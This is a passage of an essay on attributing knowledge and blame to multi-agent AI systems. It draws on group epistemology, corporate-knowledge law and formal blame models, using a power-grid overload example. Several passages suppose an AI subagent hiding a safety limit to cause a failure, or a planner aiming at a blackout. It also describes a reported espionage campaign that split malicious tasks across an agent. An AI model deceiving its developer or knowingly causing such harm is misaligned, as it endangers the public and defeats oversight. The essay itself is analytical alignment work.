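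*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that a group can have distributed knowledge of something its members would not know even after talking to one another. Informal descriptions of distributed knowledge often suggest otherwise, including one in the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1995). The paper's counterexample also applies to version C. The statement "the line will overload and the planner does not know it" is true in the one world that remains after the intersection, so the two components have distributed knowledge of it. But the planner can never know it, because once the planner learns of the overload, the second half of the statement is false.

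Distributed knowledge therefore describes the situation before anyone communicated. On one reading that Ågotnes and Wáng accept, it is what a third party would know if they had access to every member's information. An investigator who reads the complete logs after the accident has that access, and can truthfully report that the parts of the system together held all the facts. This does not show that anything in the system had access to all of them at the time.

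For the situation after an exchange, Ågotnes and Wáng add an operator R, where R*q* means that *q* is true once the members have shared all their information. Sharing shrinks each member's set of possible worlds to the intersection. The exact relation to common knowledge is:

RC*q* ↔ DR*q*

When a group's members share everything they know, a statement becomes common knowledge if and only if the group had distributed knowledge beforehand that it would be true afterwards. The overload meets this condition because talking about a line does not change its limit or its load. If the planner and the retrieval step shared everything they knew, both would know about the danger.

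The operator doesn't specify how the members share what they know, or whether they will. The agents that Li and colleagues tested often failed to mention decisive facts even when their only task was discussion. The order of the exchanges also matters. If the planner shares everything with the retrieval step and then with the subagent that sets the load, the subagent learns the limit. If the planner talks to the subagent first, the subagent never learns it, even though the same pairs have shared the same amount.

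### Groups and mere collections

Distributed knowledge (D) applies to any set of agents. The retrieval step and a stranger's phone have distributed knowledge of many things, but nobody would say that they know these things as a group. Philosophers who credit groups with knowledge therefore usually require some structure. LSE's *Who Knows?* contrasts a university committee with the inhabitants of Edinburgh, who may all know something, and even know that the others know it, without forming a group agent, as a committee can. Kallestrup (2025) distinguishes two sources of structure, joint commitments and networks in which members depend on one another's thinking. The components of the grid system form such a network by design, whether or not they have joint commitments.

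On a simpler, *summative* account, a group's knowledge consists only of what all, most or some of its members know. Shokri attributes a simple summative account of group belief to Anthony Quinton. On this approach, the group in Version C does not know of the overload, because none of its members does. The answer for Version B depends on how many members must know, because only one component has both facts.

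The usual counterexample to summativism, the view that a group knows something only if some member does, is the navigation team of a warship, the USS Palau. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) takes the case from Edwin Hutchins's 1995 account. Each member of the team contributes a piece of information and none knows the ship's position, yet the ship still steers correctly. A summativist can refuse to call this knowledge, as Hiller and Randall acknowledge, but then has to explain the successful steering another way. The case is less useful for version C than it might seem, because the Palau's crew and instruments combine the pieces and use the result to guide the ship, whereas the grid system never combines its two numbers.

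### What the members accept together

Margaret Gilbert holds that what a group believes depends on what its members have committed themselves to. According to *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), her view is that a group believes something if and only if its members have each openly and intentionally expressed their willingness to accept it jointly, and this is common knowledge in the group. They need not believe it privately. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of a jury whose members have all heard reliable hearsay against the defendant, which the judge has ruled inadmissible. On the admissible evidence, the jury may justifiably find him innocent even though every juror thinks he is guilty.

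No component in version C has expressed anything about an overload, so on this account the system has no belief about it, let alone knowledge. The account also implies that the system in version A has no such belief if the planner has information about the danger but does not express it, which is harder to accept.

The Philosophers' Magazine objects that members could then choose what their group has reason to believe. In its example, everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence that smoking causes cancer, but for financial and legal reasons nobody will accept it as the company's reason to print warnings. It seems absurd that the company would therefore lack that reason. A defender of Gilbert could reply that her account is about what a group believes, and that a company can be to blame for refusing to believe something. That reply may work for the account of belief, but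 it would not help anyone applying the knowledge criterion, because a group could make its misalignment count as a mistake by refusing to accept bad news.

### Procedures for forming a judgment

Christian List and Philip Pettit consider groups that have a procedure for turning their members' judgments into a group judgment. In one such procedure, the members vote on the premises and the group draws the conclusion. Suppose a power line will overload if a maintenance notice is still in force, the load is 80 MW, and no other line will carry part of it. Three components vote on these premises, and each rejects a different one and accepts the other two. Every premise passes two to one, so the group concludes that the line will overload, even though none of the components accepts that conclusion.

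The members' votes and the procedure for combining them determine the group's judgment, so nothing about it is mysterious. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* mentions List and Pettit's comparison with dots on a grid, whose positions determine the shape they form.

Procedures of this kind can go badly wrong, though. The Philosophers' Magazine describes 99 prison guards who all believe that exactly one of three inmates is planning an escape. Thirty-three suspect Alan, 33 suspect Bart and 33 suspect Chris, each with good reason. For each inmate, then, 66 guards believe he is not the one. If the group adopts the majority view on every question, it believes that one of the three is planning an escape and also that none of them is. Voting only on the premises (whether each inmate is planning an escape) removes the contradiction, but the group then concludes that nobody is planning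 one, which every guard rejects.

The system in version C has no procedure that takes in both the limit and the load, so it forms no judgment about the overload. A shield would add such a procedure, and its output could count as the system's judgment even if no language model in the system had reached it. But whether the system knows something would then depend on what the developer chose to build, so a developer could keep it ignorant by leaving out the step that draws unwelcome conclusions. This is the same trick the tobacco company used, applied at an earlier stage.

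### Knowledge that nobody is aware of

Alexander Bird goes further and holds that a group can know something that no member is aware of. Hiller and Randall quote his three conditions. The group must characteristically produce statements, have mechanisms that make those statements more likely to be true, and use the statements in its actions or further thinking. Science meets these conditions through publications, peer review and the use of its findings in policy and research.

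Povich recounts two cases that show how radical Bird's view is. Dr Q, a recluse, makes a discovery and dies without publishing it, so she knew it but the scientific community did not. Dr N publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, but everybody forgets it after her death. According to Bird, the community still knows her result because the paper keeps it accessible.

The maintenance notice in the grid system's document store resembles Dr N's paper, so there is a fairly good case on Bird's account that the system knew the limit. But no document states the overload and no component derived it, so it is more like a cure that would follow from two papers in separate journals if anyone read them together. Bird's conditions concern what a group produces, and the system in version C never produced the conclusion that 80 exceeds 60, so even on this generous account it probably did not know about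 the overload.

Jennifer Lackey thinks Bird is wrong even about Dr N. *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know* (Koscholke 2020) quotes her comparison with an unopened letter on a desk, in which a friend confesses to a crime. The owner of the desk is in a position to know about the crime but does not know about it until she reads the letter. Lackey sees no reason to treat a community with an unread journal article differently. On her account, a group has a justified belief only if a significant share of its *operative members*, roughly those responsible for what the group believes, justifiably hold that belief themselves. Their grounds must also fit together and still support the belief once all the evidence is disclosed. Version C fails the first condition because no component believes that the line will overload.

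She also argues that if a group knows something, it should be rational for the group to act on it. In a case that Hiller and Randall discuss, the 47 members of a United Nations commission feed figures into a computer, which calculates that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and sends the result to the *New York Times* before any member has seen it. If the members then had to vote on funding that depended on the birth rate, they would vote as if the result did not exist.

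Hiller and Randall answer that a vote among uninformed members is the wrong way for this group to use what it knows, just as a poll of the Palau's crew would be the wrong way to find the ship's position. The commission could have decided in advance to let the computer's result settle its vote. Povich similarly distinguishes between acting on knowledge, where the knowledge helps produce the action, and merely acting in accordance with it. He imagines an automated system that finds Dr N's forgotten paper, checks its statistics and passes the result to a second system, which recommends developing a drug. On his account, the community has acted on the finding even though the person who clicks "approve" doesn't know it.

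These are good answers for groups with a working channel from the information to the decision. They do not support attributing knowledge to the system in version C, which has no such channel. Hiller and Randall argue that group knowledge depends on a structure that functions properly for the group's purposes, and one purpose of the grid system was to keep each load within its limit.

Lackey also asks what happens when members believe the opposite of what their group supposedly knows, as when most scientists come to reject Dr N's result. Povich suggests that Dr N's paper undermines their belief, because a reliable search of past results would have corrected it. That reply is much weaker for the dispatch subagent, which did search but missed the maintenance notice, and so believed the limit was 100 MW.

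### The shared password

The best case for saying yes in version C comes from Koscholke. The founder of a lemonade company protects the recipe with a password. She tells the first employee the first character. She tells the second that if the first character is X, the second is Y, and she continues this way to the last employee. None of them knows the last character, but together their information implies it. Koscholke thinks the group knows the password because it can reveal the recipe when it decides to, and because anyone who passed written questions into a closed room would get the same answers from the group as from one person who knew the password. The founder could also naturally say that she wanted the whole group to know it, but no smaller part.

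Lackey objects that the employees are only in a position to know. Koscholke replies that knowledge does not always require access. For example, someone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that either today is Thursday or some other claim is true, even if they have never thought about the other claim. But this example needs only one fact, which the person already knows. It does not show that a group knows what follows from two facts when different members each know one of them. That point is also in dispute when courts consider adding up the knowledge of a company's employees. Koscholke considers neither side's arguments conclusive.

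The password case also differs from the overload in a way that affects the verdict. The founder set up the scheme so that the employees could combine their pieces when they needed the recipe. In version C, nothing prompts the components to combine the limit and the load before the power flows. If an operator had asked whether the evening's load was safe, the planner might have queried the document store, compared the numbers and answered correctly. By the test in Koscholke's closed room, the system knew. But no operator asked, and the system did not run that check unprompted before it sent 80 MW.

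## How does the law decide whose knowledge counts as an organisation's?

A court has to reach a verdict even in cases that philosophers can leave unresolved, such as that of the shared password. Many legal rules apply only to someone who acted knowingly, so judges often have to decide whether a company knew something. They have mostly done this without a theory of group knowledge, using rules for the *attribution of knowledge*, which treat what one person knows as known by a larger body. Judges disagree about whether they may combine facts that different people knew, which is the difficulty in version C of the grid example.

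### Agents and principals

In law, an *agent* is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the *principal*. Courts generally *impute* to the principal what the agent learns in the course of that work, which means they treat the principal as knowing it even if the agent never passed it on.

In *Re Hampshire Land Company* (1896), a company had borrowed from a building society without its own shareholders' proper approval. The same man was secretary of both organisations and knew of the irregularity. If the court imputed his knowledge to the society, the society could not recover its loan. The judge, Vaughan Williams, thought the case was much more like a recognised exception to imputation, in which the agent is defrauding the principal. An agent who is cheating a principal is very unlikely to report it, and imputing the agent's knowledge would add to the principal's losses.

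But courts do not apply the exception every time an agent has been dishonest. Lim's *Attribution and the Fraud Exception* discusses Moulin Global Eyecare, a Hong Kong company that overpaid tax because its directors had deliberately inflated its profits. The company later became insolvent and applied for a refund. Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal attributed the directors' fraud to the company and refused the refund.

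The fraud exception would give a strange result for AI systems. Suppose the survey subagent in the grid system hid the limit from the planner to make the line fail. Under the exception, its knowledge would not count as the system's, even though a component that knowingly works against the developer is the clearest case of misalignment. This is because the exception is meant to protect a principal from the consequences of being deceived, while the knowledge criterion is meant to detect the component responsible for the deceit.

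### Attribution by purpose

A company usually has many agents, and a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The standard answer used to be the person who was the company's "directing mind and will". A lecture from Lincoln's Inn (2018) traces the phrase to a case about a ship that ran aground after its engines failed because of poor maintenance. The court had to decide whether the cargo had been lost without the "actual fault or privity" of the company that owned the ship. The test works better for a small firm, whose owner knows what is going on, than for a large one, whose directors may know little about what employees do in its name.

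The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, displaced it in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian was an investment management company in Hong Kong. In 1990, two of its managers, Koo and Ng, joined a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and pay for it with the company's own money. To fund the purchase until they controlled that money, they misused their share-trading authority to put up funds that Meridian managed. Their associates spent NZ$18.2 million on the target's shares, which briefly gave Meridian a substantial holding.

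New Zealand law required a company that knew it had such a holding to give notice of it. Meridian gave no notice, and neither its board nor its managing director had known about the purchase. The New Zealand Court of Appeal still ruled against Meridian because it considered Koo, the chief investment officer, to be the company's directing mind and will.

The Privy Council reached the same result for a different reason. Lord Hoffmann, giving the judgment, held that a court starts with the company's constitution, company law and the general rules of agency. If these would defeat the purpose of applying a particular law to companies, the court has to devise a special rule for that law. Given the policy behind the notice requirement, a company knew of its holding once the person who had acquired it with the company's authority knew. Koo's knowledge therefore counted as the company's, whether or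 not he was its directing mind in any general sense.

Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Meridian* that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. Whose knowledge counts as the company's can therefore differ from one law to the next. He pointed out that a company is not guilty of manslaughter simply because an employee it authorised to drive a lorry kills someone by driving recklessly.

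Koo and Ng were abusing their positions, but their knowledge still counted against Meridian. This is consistent with the fraud exception if the exception exists to protect a principal from its own agent, because a duty to give notice benefits people outside the company.

Under a rule like the one in *Meridian*, a court could count the planner's knowledge in version A of the grid example, because the planner has authority to order the load. But such a rule only selects whose knowledge counts, so a court could not use it to find knowledge in version C, where no component knew of the overload. The court would need a rule that combines what several people know.

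### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, endorsed a rule of that kind. US law required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 cash withdrawals above that amount. Each time, he handed one teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash in a lump sum. The bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

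The bank's failure to report was a crime only if it was wilful, so the prosecution had to prove that the bank knew of its duty. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge "is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this instruction allowed a jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. It argued that a company does not know something merely because two parts of it each have half the information.

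The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and that the pieces together make up the company's knowledge of an operation. Otherwise a company could plead innocence because no single employee had put the pieces together. The court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank with the usual divided structure.

But the ruling let the jury add up only knowledge. The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee wilfully failed to file a report or because the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. There was also evidence against individuals. The two head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to file reports. A former teller testified that one of them had once chosen not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

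If the jury believed that testimony, it did not need to combine what different employees knew. But both head tellers and McDonough were acquitted at the trial, so it is unclear how far the bank's conviction rested on what any one employee knew.

### Two innocent people and a bungalow

English judges had rejected a similar argument decades earlier, in the Court of Appeal's *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952). A couple bought a bungalow for £2,400 after an estate agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks appeared soon after they moved in, and an investigation showed that the building had settled four times before. The seller, Strain, knew facts that made Skinner's statement untrue, but he had not authorised it and did not know Skinner was making it. Skinner did not know those facts. The couple sued for fraudulent misrepresentation.

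The information was divided as in version C. Strain knew about the building and Skinner knew what he was telling the buyers, but only someone who knew both could see that he was telling them something false. The buyers' lawyer argued that principal and agent are one in law, so it did not matter which of them made the statement and which knew the facts. An appeal decision from 1936 seemed to support him.

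The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had written an article on this problem before he became a judge. He distinguished a "fraudulent division", in which the principal deliberately withholds information in the hope that the agent will say something false, from an "innocent division", in which the principal withholds it inadvertently. The principal is liable for a fraudulent division. Devlin did not believe some of Strain's evidence and acquitted him of fraud only "with reservations". That left an innocent division. Devlin accepted that one person's knowledge can be added to another's, but he saw "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent so as to produce dishonesty".

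The Court of Appeal agreed and dismissed the buyers' appeal. Two of its three judges said the 1936 decision rested on the fraud of one employee, who had himself supplied the false information.

Devlin's trial judgment in *Armstrong v Strain* also separated two senses of knowing a fact. In the broader sense, a person knows a fact if they once heard it and "pigeon-holed" it somewhere in the brain. Deceit requires the narrower sense, in which the person is fully conscious of the fact. Devlin described an innocent principal's knowledge as the kind a person can display under direct questioning. Koscholke's closed room tests for something very close to this, so a group could pass the test and still lack the knowledge that fraud requires. Shah and colleagues' expansive notion of knowledge is much nearer to the pigeon-holed sense, since it includes facts that a model holds but cannot put into words.

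Singleton, one of the appeal judges, thought that cases involving companies might be harder. He said that if an officer of a company writes something untrue while many other officers know the truth, a court may well find that the writer did not believe it or did not care whether it was true. The court must still find fault in one person. It treats the colleagues' knowledge as evidence of what the writer thought and does not add it to the writer's own.

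### The objection to a collective pool

In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, went further and refused to add together employees' knowledge to decide what a company knew under one important statute. The company, SAIC, had contracts to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on possible standards for releasing recycled radioactive materials. The contracts obliged it to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. During the same period it worked for two companies on a project that involved recycling such materials, and the NRC concluded that it had not properly disclosed this work.

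The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The trial judge told the jury to combine what SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and awarded $78 for breach of contract. With tripled damages and penalties under the Act, the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

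The D.C. Circuit set aside the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. The instruction let the jury find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if nobody in the company knew about both the NRC contract and the other work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. A failure of communication would then count as fraud, although Congress had not meant the statute to punish honest mistakes or mere negligence. The instruction also let the jury combine the knowledge of potentially thousands of ordinary employees with that of the senior officers.

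The government relied on the *Bank of New England* decision. The D.C. Circuit replied that the wrongful intent in that case had depended on particular employees, and that the False Claims Act already dealt with companies that divide up information. The statute defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a company's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff can use this to show that it was reckless or deliberately ignorant, but the company is not liable if the plaintiff can show neither.

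The ruling did not clear SAIC. Some employees knew about both the duty to disclose conflicts and the company's other business relationships, and a jury could have found against SAIC on that basis alone.

### Can innocent fragments make a guilty whole?

The First Circuit allowed a jury to find that a company knew something even though no single employee had put the information together, whereas the D.C. Circuit did not. The courts were applying different statutes, so their decisions are compatible, but their reasons conflict. Both wanted to stop companies from escaping liability by dividing information among their staff. The First Circuit counted employees' combined knowledge as the company's, whatever had caused the division, while the D.C. Circuit's approach depends on why the information was divided.

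The D.C. Circuit has the better argument where a law is aimed at dishonesty. Employees' combined knowledge can be the same whether two departments failed to communicate by accident or were deliberately kept apart, so a rule based on that total treats both cases alike. But the D.C. Circuit's approach makes cases harder to prove, and a company that is careless about its internal communications, but not reckless, will escape liability for fraud. The First Circuit's rule is easier to defend where a law imposes a duty on the organisation itself, such as a duty to file a report, and the organisation is fully able to bring the facts together.

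The three approaches give different results for Version C. Under the First Circuit's rule, the grid system knew of the overload because its components had both the limit and the load. On Devlin's reasoning, combining the two numbers would not create a guilty mind. The D.C. Circuit's approach would require an investigator to find out why nothing compared them. A developer who had ignored repeated warnings about this gap would be in a far worse position than one who had tested the system carefully and missed it.

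### The programmer's knowledge

Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program acts and no employee is involved at the time. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered trades between automated systems on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. One customer, B2C2, used trading software that offered the currency Ether at 10 Bitcoin each, far above the market price, whenever the exchange had few or no other orders. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set this "deep price" in advance.

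In April 2017, Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange ran short of orders after Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems. The exchange also began to close the positions of customers who were trading with borrowed money, and automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy Ether at the best available price, which was B2C2's. Quoine then reversed the trades without B2C2's agreement, and B2C2 sued. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld the trial judge's decision that Quoine was liable. Lord Mance dissented.

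Quoine's defence was *unilateral mistake*, under which a contract may fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. Quoine argued that the buyers had believed they were trading close to the market price. The majority doubted that this was a mistake about a term of the contracts, but still considered whether B2C2 had known of it. To decide this, it looked to Boonen's knowledge. It asked whether, when he programmed the software, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

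The majority accepted that programmers cannot predict the future, so the programmer had to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports that the majority considered the programmer's knowledge because an algorithm generally does only what its programmer set it to do. The relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes that this was longer than the period the trial court had considered. Quoine had wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trade, with all the information available at that moment. The majority rejected this as artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without any such final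 check.

On the facts, Boonen did not have the necessary knowledge. He had set the deep price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events and partly to keep the software running continuously. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price and had not considered how the exchange treated customers who traded with borrowed money. He learned of the faults only after the trades.

The majority's approach works for software whose behaviour its programmer has fixed in advance. But the developer of a language model does not set the model's output for each input, and the relevant facts may enter its context long after anyone last changed the code. If no person saw the figures that the planner had in version A of the grid example, a court that looked only at people's knowledge would find no knowledge of them.

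*Quoine* did not settle how the law should treat such a program. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when such an AI system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

### A chatbot that contradicted its own website

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the true information and the false statement were in different parts of the airline's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket date, even after they had travelled. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of $1,630.36,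 applied for the reduction and did not get it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of it against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

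Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers did not need to decide what the chatbot or the airline knew. It was enough that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The case therefore need not be read as attributing the web page's information to the chatbot. The buyers of the bungalow, by contrast, had to prove fraud, and they lost. Their lawyer asked to keep open the possibility of a claim in negligence, but an earlier decision prevented the Court of Appeal from considering it. If that claim had been available, Strain and Skinner's honesty would not have been a complete defence.

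*Moffatt* is also weak authority on anything beyond its facts. In an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial, though he expected many similar cases.

### Where the comparison with companies fails

In most of these cases, the courts could hear from the people whose knowledge was in dispute. A teller described what her superior had decided, SAIC's employees acknowledged what they knew about the other projects, and the trial judge in *Quoine* heard evidence about why Boonen had set the deep price. An investigator can question a language model too, but a new instance with the same weights lacks the context the earlier instance had when it acted, so its explanation of that action may be a plausible guess. A complete log partly makes up for this because it shows exactly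 what text each component received, which is more than anyone can usually establish about an employee, but it does not show which parts of that text affected the output.

Employees also have duties to report. Treating a company as knowing what its staff know is fairer if the staff were supposed to pass it on and the company could discipline them for failing to. The survey subagent had no such general duty. If the developer had instructed every subagent to pass on any safety limit it found, an investigator could learn something about the subagent from its failure to do so.

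Another difference is that courts attribute knowledge to a company in order to decide whether the company is liable. A company can be liable because it is a legal person, which can own property, make contracts and pay damages. An AI system is not a legal person. In *Quoine* and *Moffatt*, the parties were companies and a customer, and the courts did not need to decide whether the software knew anything. If a court did attribute a component's knowledge to someone, it would be to the company that built or used the system. The knowledge criterion instead has to keep the system separate from its developer, because it compares what the system knew with what the developer intended.

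The main argument for adding up knowledge is also much weaker for an AI system. The First Circuit feared that a company would otherwise benefit from dividing information among its employees, and a company controls how it organises them. The grid system's developer, not the system itself, chose to keep the limit in one component and the load in another. If that choice was reckless, the developer is at fault, but that gives no reason to conclude that the system knowingly caused the harm.

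## Who is at fault when one component knows and another acts?

In versions A and B of the grid example, one component has both the limit and the load, so nobody has to combine pieces of knowledge from several components, as courts have had to do with a company's employees. But a different component sends the power. In version A the planner orders it to, while in version B the retrieval step only fails to warn it. Criminal law has a long-established rule for people who do harm through someone who does not know the relevant facts. It is harder to decide when failing to warn deserves blame, and the most exact accounts of this come from computer science and logic.

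### The innocent agent

A person who tricks someone else into committing a crime is guilty of that crime. Lawyers call the tricked person an *innocent agent*. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to Australia's federal criminal code, illustrates the doctrine with the English case of *Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the poison and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treats the child's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder.

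The Australian code holds a person responsible for an offence through another's conduct only if the person has the state of mind that the offence requires and *procures* the conduct, meaning intentionally brings it about. According to Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, the doctrine of innocent agency makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory to something that was no crime on the agent's part. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, argued against Williams's view of the doctrine.

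Version A fits the rule well. The planner had both numbers and deliberately caused the transmission, so the overload counts as its act, and the subagent is in the position of the nurse's son. The result would be the same if the order had reached a subagent other than the one the planner chose, just as it did not help the mother that the wrong person gave the poison. The prosecution does not have to prove that the agent was innocent, and an investigator could likewise find the planner at fault without first settling what the subagent knew.

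The guide also describes a fraudster who posts a false order for goods and sends an unwitting person to collect them. The law combines the deception and the collection into one offence. In *Armstrong v. Strain*, by contrast, the judges refused to find fraud by combining what two honest people knew. Courts readily attribute other people's acts to someone with a guilty mind, but they are much more reluctant to combine several innocent people's knowledge into a guilty mind. That is a good reason to treat version A as a clearer case than version C.

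A planner does not meet the procuring requirement if it wrongly expected the subagent to know the limit and reduce the load. It could have predicted the harm, but it did not intentionally cause 80 MW to be transmitted.

Even a planner that does procure the transmission may not want the damage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that, roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. A planner that wanted only to meet the evening's demand would have given the same order if the line were indestructible, so it did not intend to burn the line out. A planner that wanted a blackout would have had no reason to give that order, so it did intend the damage. The knowledge criterion classes both as misaligned because both knew, but the developer would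 have to correct a disregard for damage in the first and a harmful aim in the second.

### The confused deputy

Software can misuse its authority even when nobody plans any harm. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could write debugging output to any file the user named. Engineers later gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user directed the debugging output to the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

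Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output, because it was correct until the engineers added the new permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed any output there.

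Hardy does not say whether the user meant to destroy the records, and his diagnosis does not depend on it. He traces the fault to a grant of authority, whereas courts applying the doctrine of innocent agency look for a guilty person behind the act. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the software security company Semgrep, predicts that networks of AI agents will produce many more programs open to this kind of confusion.

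The dispatch subagent in the grid system is one of them if it has standing permission to set any load. The equivalent of a capability would be a permission to send up to 60 MW along this line until Friday, which the software that records the maintenance would issue. The planner then couldn't make the subagent send 80 MW, whether or not the planner knew about the limit. This would prevent the accident in versions A, B and C, and the developer wouldn't have to work out in advance which component might know what.

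### When the user is the one who knows

Like the planner in version A, a human user can divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless and give them to different agents, none of which learns the purpose. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the user is the perpetrator. Shah and colleagues' scheme leads to the same answer because it classes such harm as misuse whatever the system knows. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which GTG-1002, a group probably backed by the Chinese state, used the company's coding agent for espionage without revealing the malicious purpose to the model.

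The system's ignorance in such a case rules out misalignment, but the harm is still not a mistake, because harm counts as a mistake only if the user did not ask for it. If one component receives enough of the parts to recognise the purpose and continues anyway, the harm could be both misuse and misalignment, an overlap that Shah and colleagues allow. If no component receives enough, more careful reasoning by each agent will not help much, and the developer needs a way to check the separate requests together.

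### Blame for an option not taken

Helping someone who is likely to do harm falls between ordering the harm and staying silent about it. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report on English law, gives the example of a shop assistant who sells a baseball bat to a customer, believing that he will probably attack someone with it. Case law suggested that the assistant was guilty of the assault. The Law Commission thought this was wrong because only the customer intended the attack. It recommended convicting the assistant only of a separate offence of assisting. The retrieval step in version B resembles the shop assistant if it supplied the data sheet with the 100 MW limit while holding the notice that made the data sheet misleading. But the subagent, unlike the customer, meant no harm.

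A retrieval step that supplied nothing could still deserve blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which treats inaction as one of the available actions. In their model of a runaway trolley, not pulling the lever is a choice with its own consequences. Blame depends on how much the agent believed another option would have helped, and on what the agent would have had to sacrifice to take it.

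Suppose an agent did *a* and the bad outcome *φ* followed. For any alternative *a*′, let

δ = max(0, Pr(*φ* if *a*) − Pr(*φ* if *a*′))

The probabilities are the ones the agent assigned before acting. The degree of blame for *a*, compared with *a*′, is

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any option. The larger *N* is, the less cost matters. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest value for any alternative. The cost term explains why we don't usually blame a man for failing to give up his own life to save someone else.

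In the form of version B where the retrieval step is a language model, the model read both records and returned a summary without a warning. If it put the chance of an overload at 95% without a warning and 5% with one, δ is 0.9. With a cost of one unit for a warning and an *N* of 10, the model's degree of blame is 0.81. If the developer had strictly limited the length of summaries, and breaking that rule raised the cost of a warning to 8 units, the degree would fall to 0.18, though with an *N* of 100 it would be 0.83. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective. A high value seems right for a power line, because an instruction to be brief should count for little against a blackout.

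Unlike the knowledge criterion, this calculation depends on why the component left the warning out. But the degree of blame applies to a single outcome, so it does not show whether the choice was wrong overall. Under this definition, someone who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one it kills.

### Dividing blame within a group

Judging agents one at a time can miss the blame that belongs to the group. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would change almost nothing. His degree of blame is therefore close to zero, even though the group is clearly to blame.

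Friedenberg and Halpern therefore also calculate blame for groups. They compare the actual likelihood of the outcome with its likelihood if the group had coordinated, then reduce the blame according to how difficult coordination would have been. A group that could not have coordinated any alternative deserves no blame. If the fishermen had no common language, they would deserve little blame even as a group.

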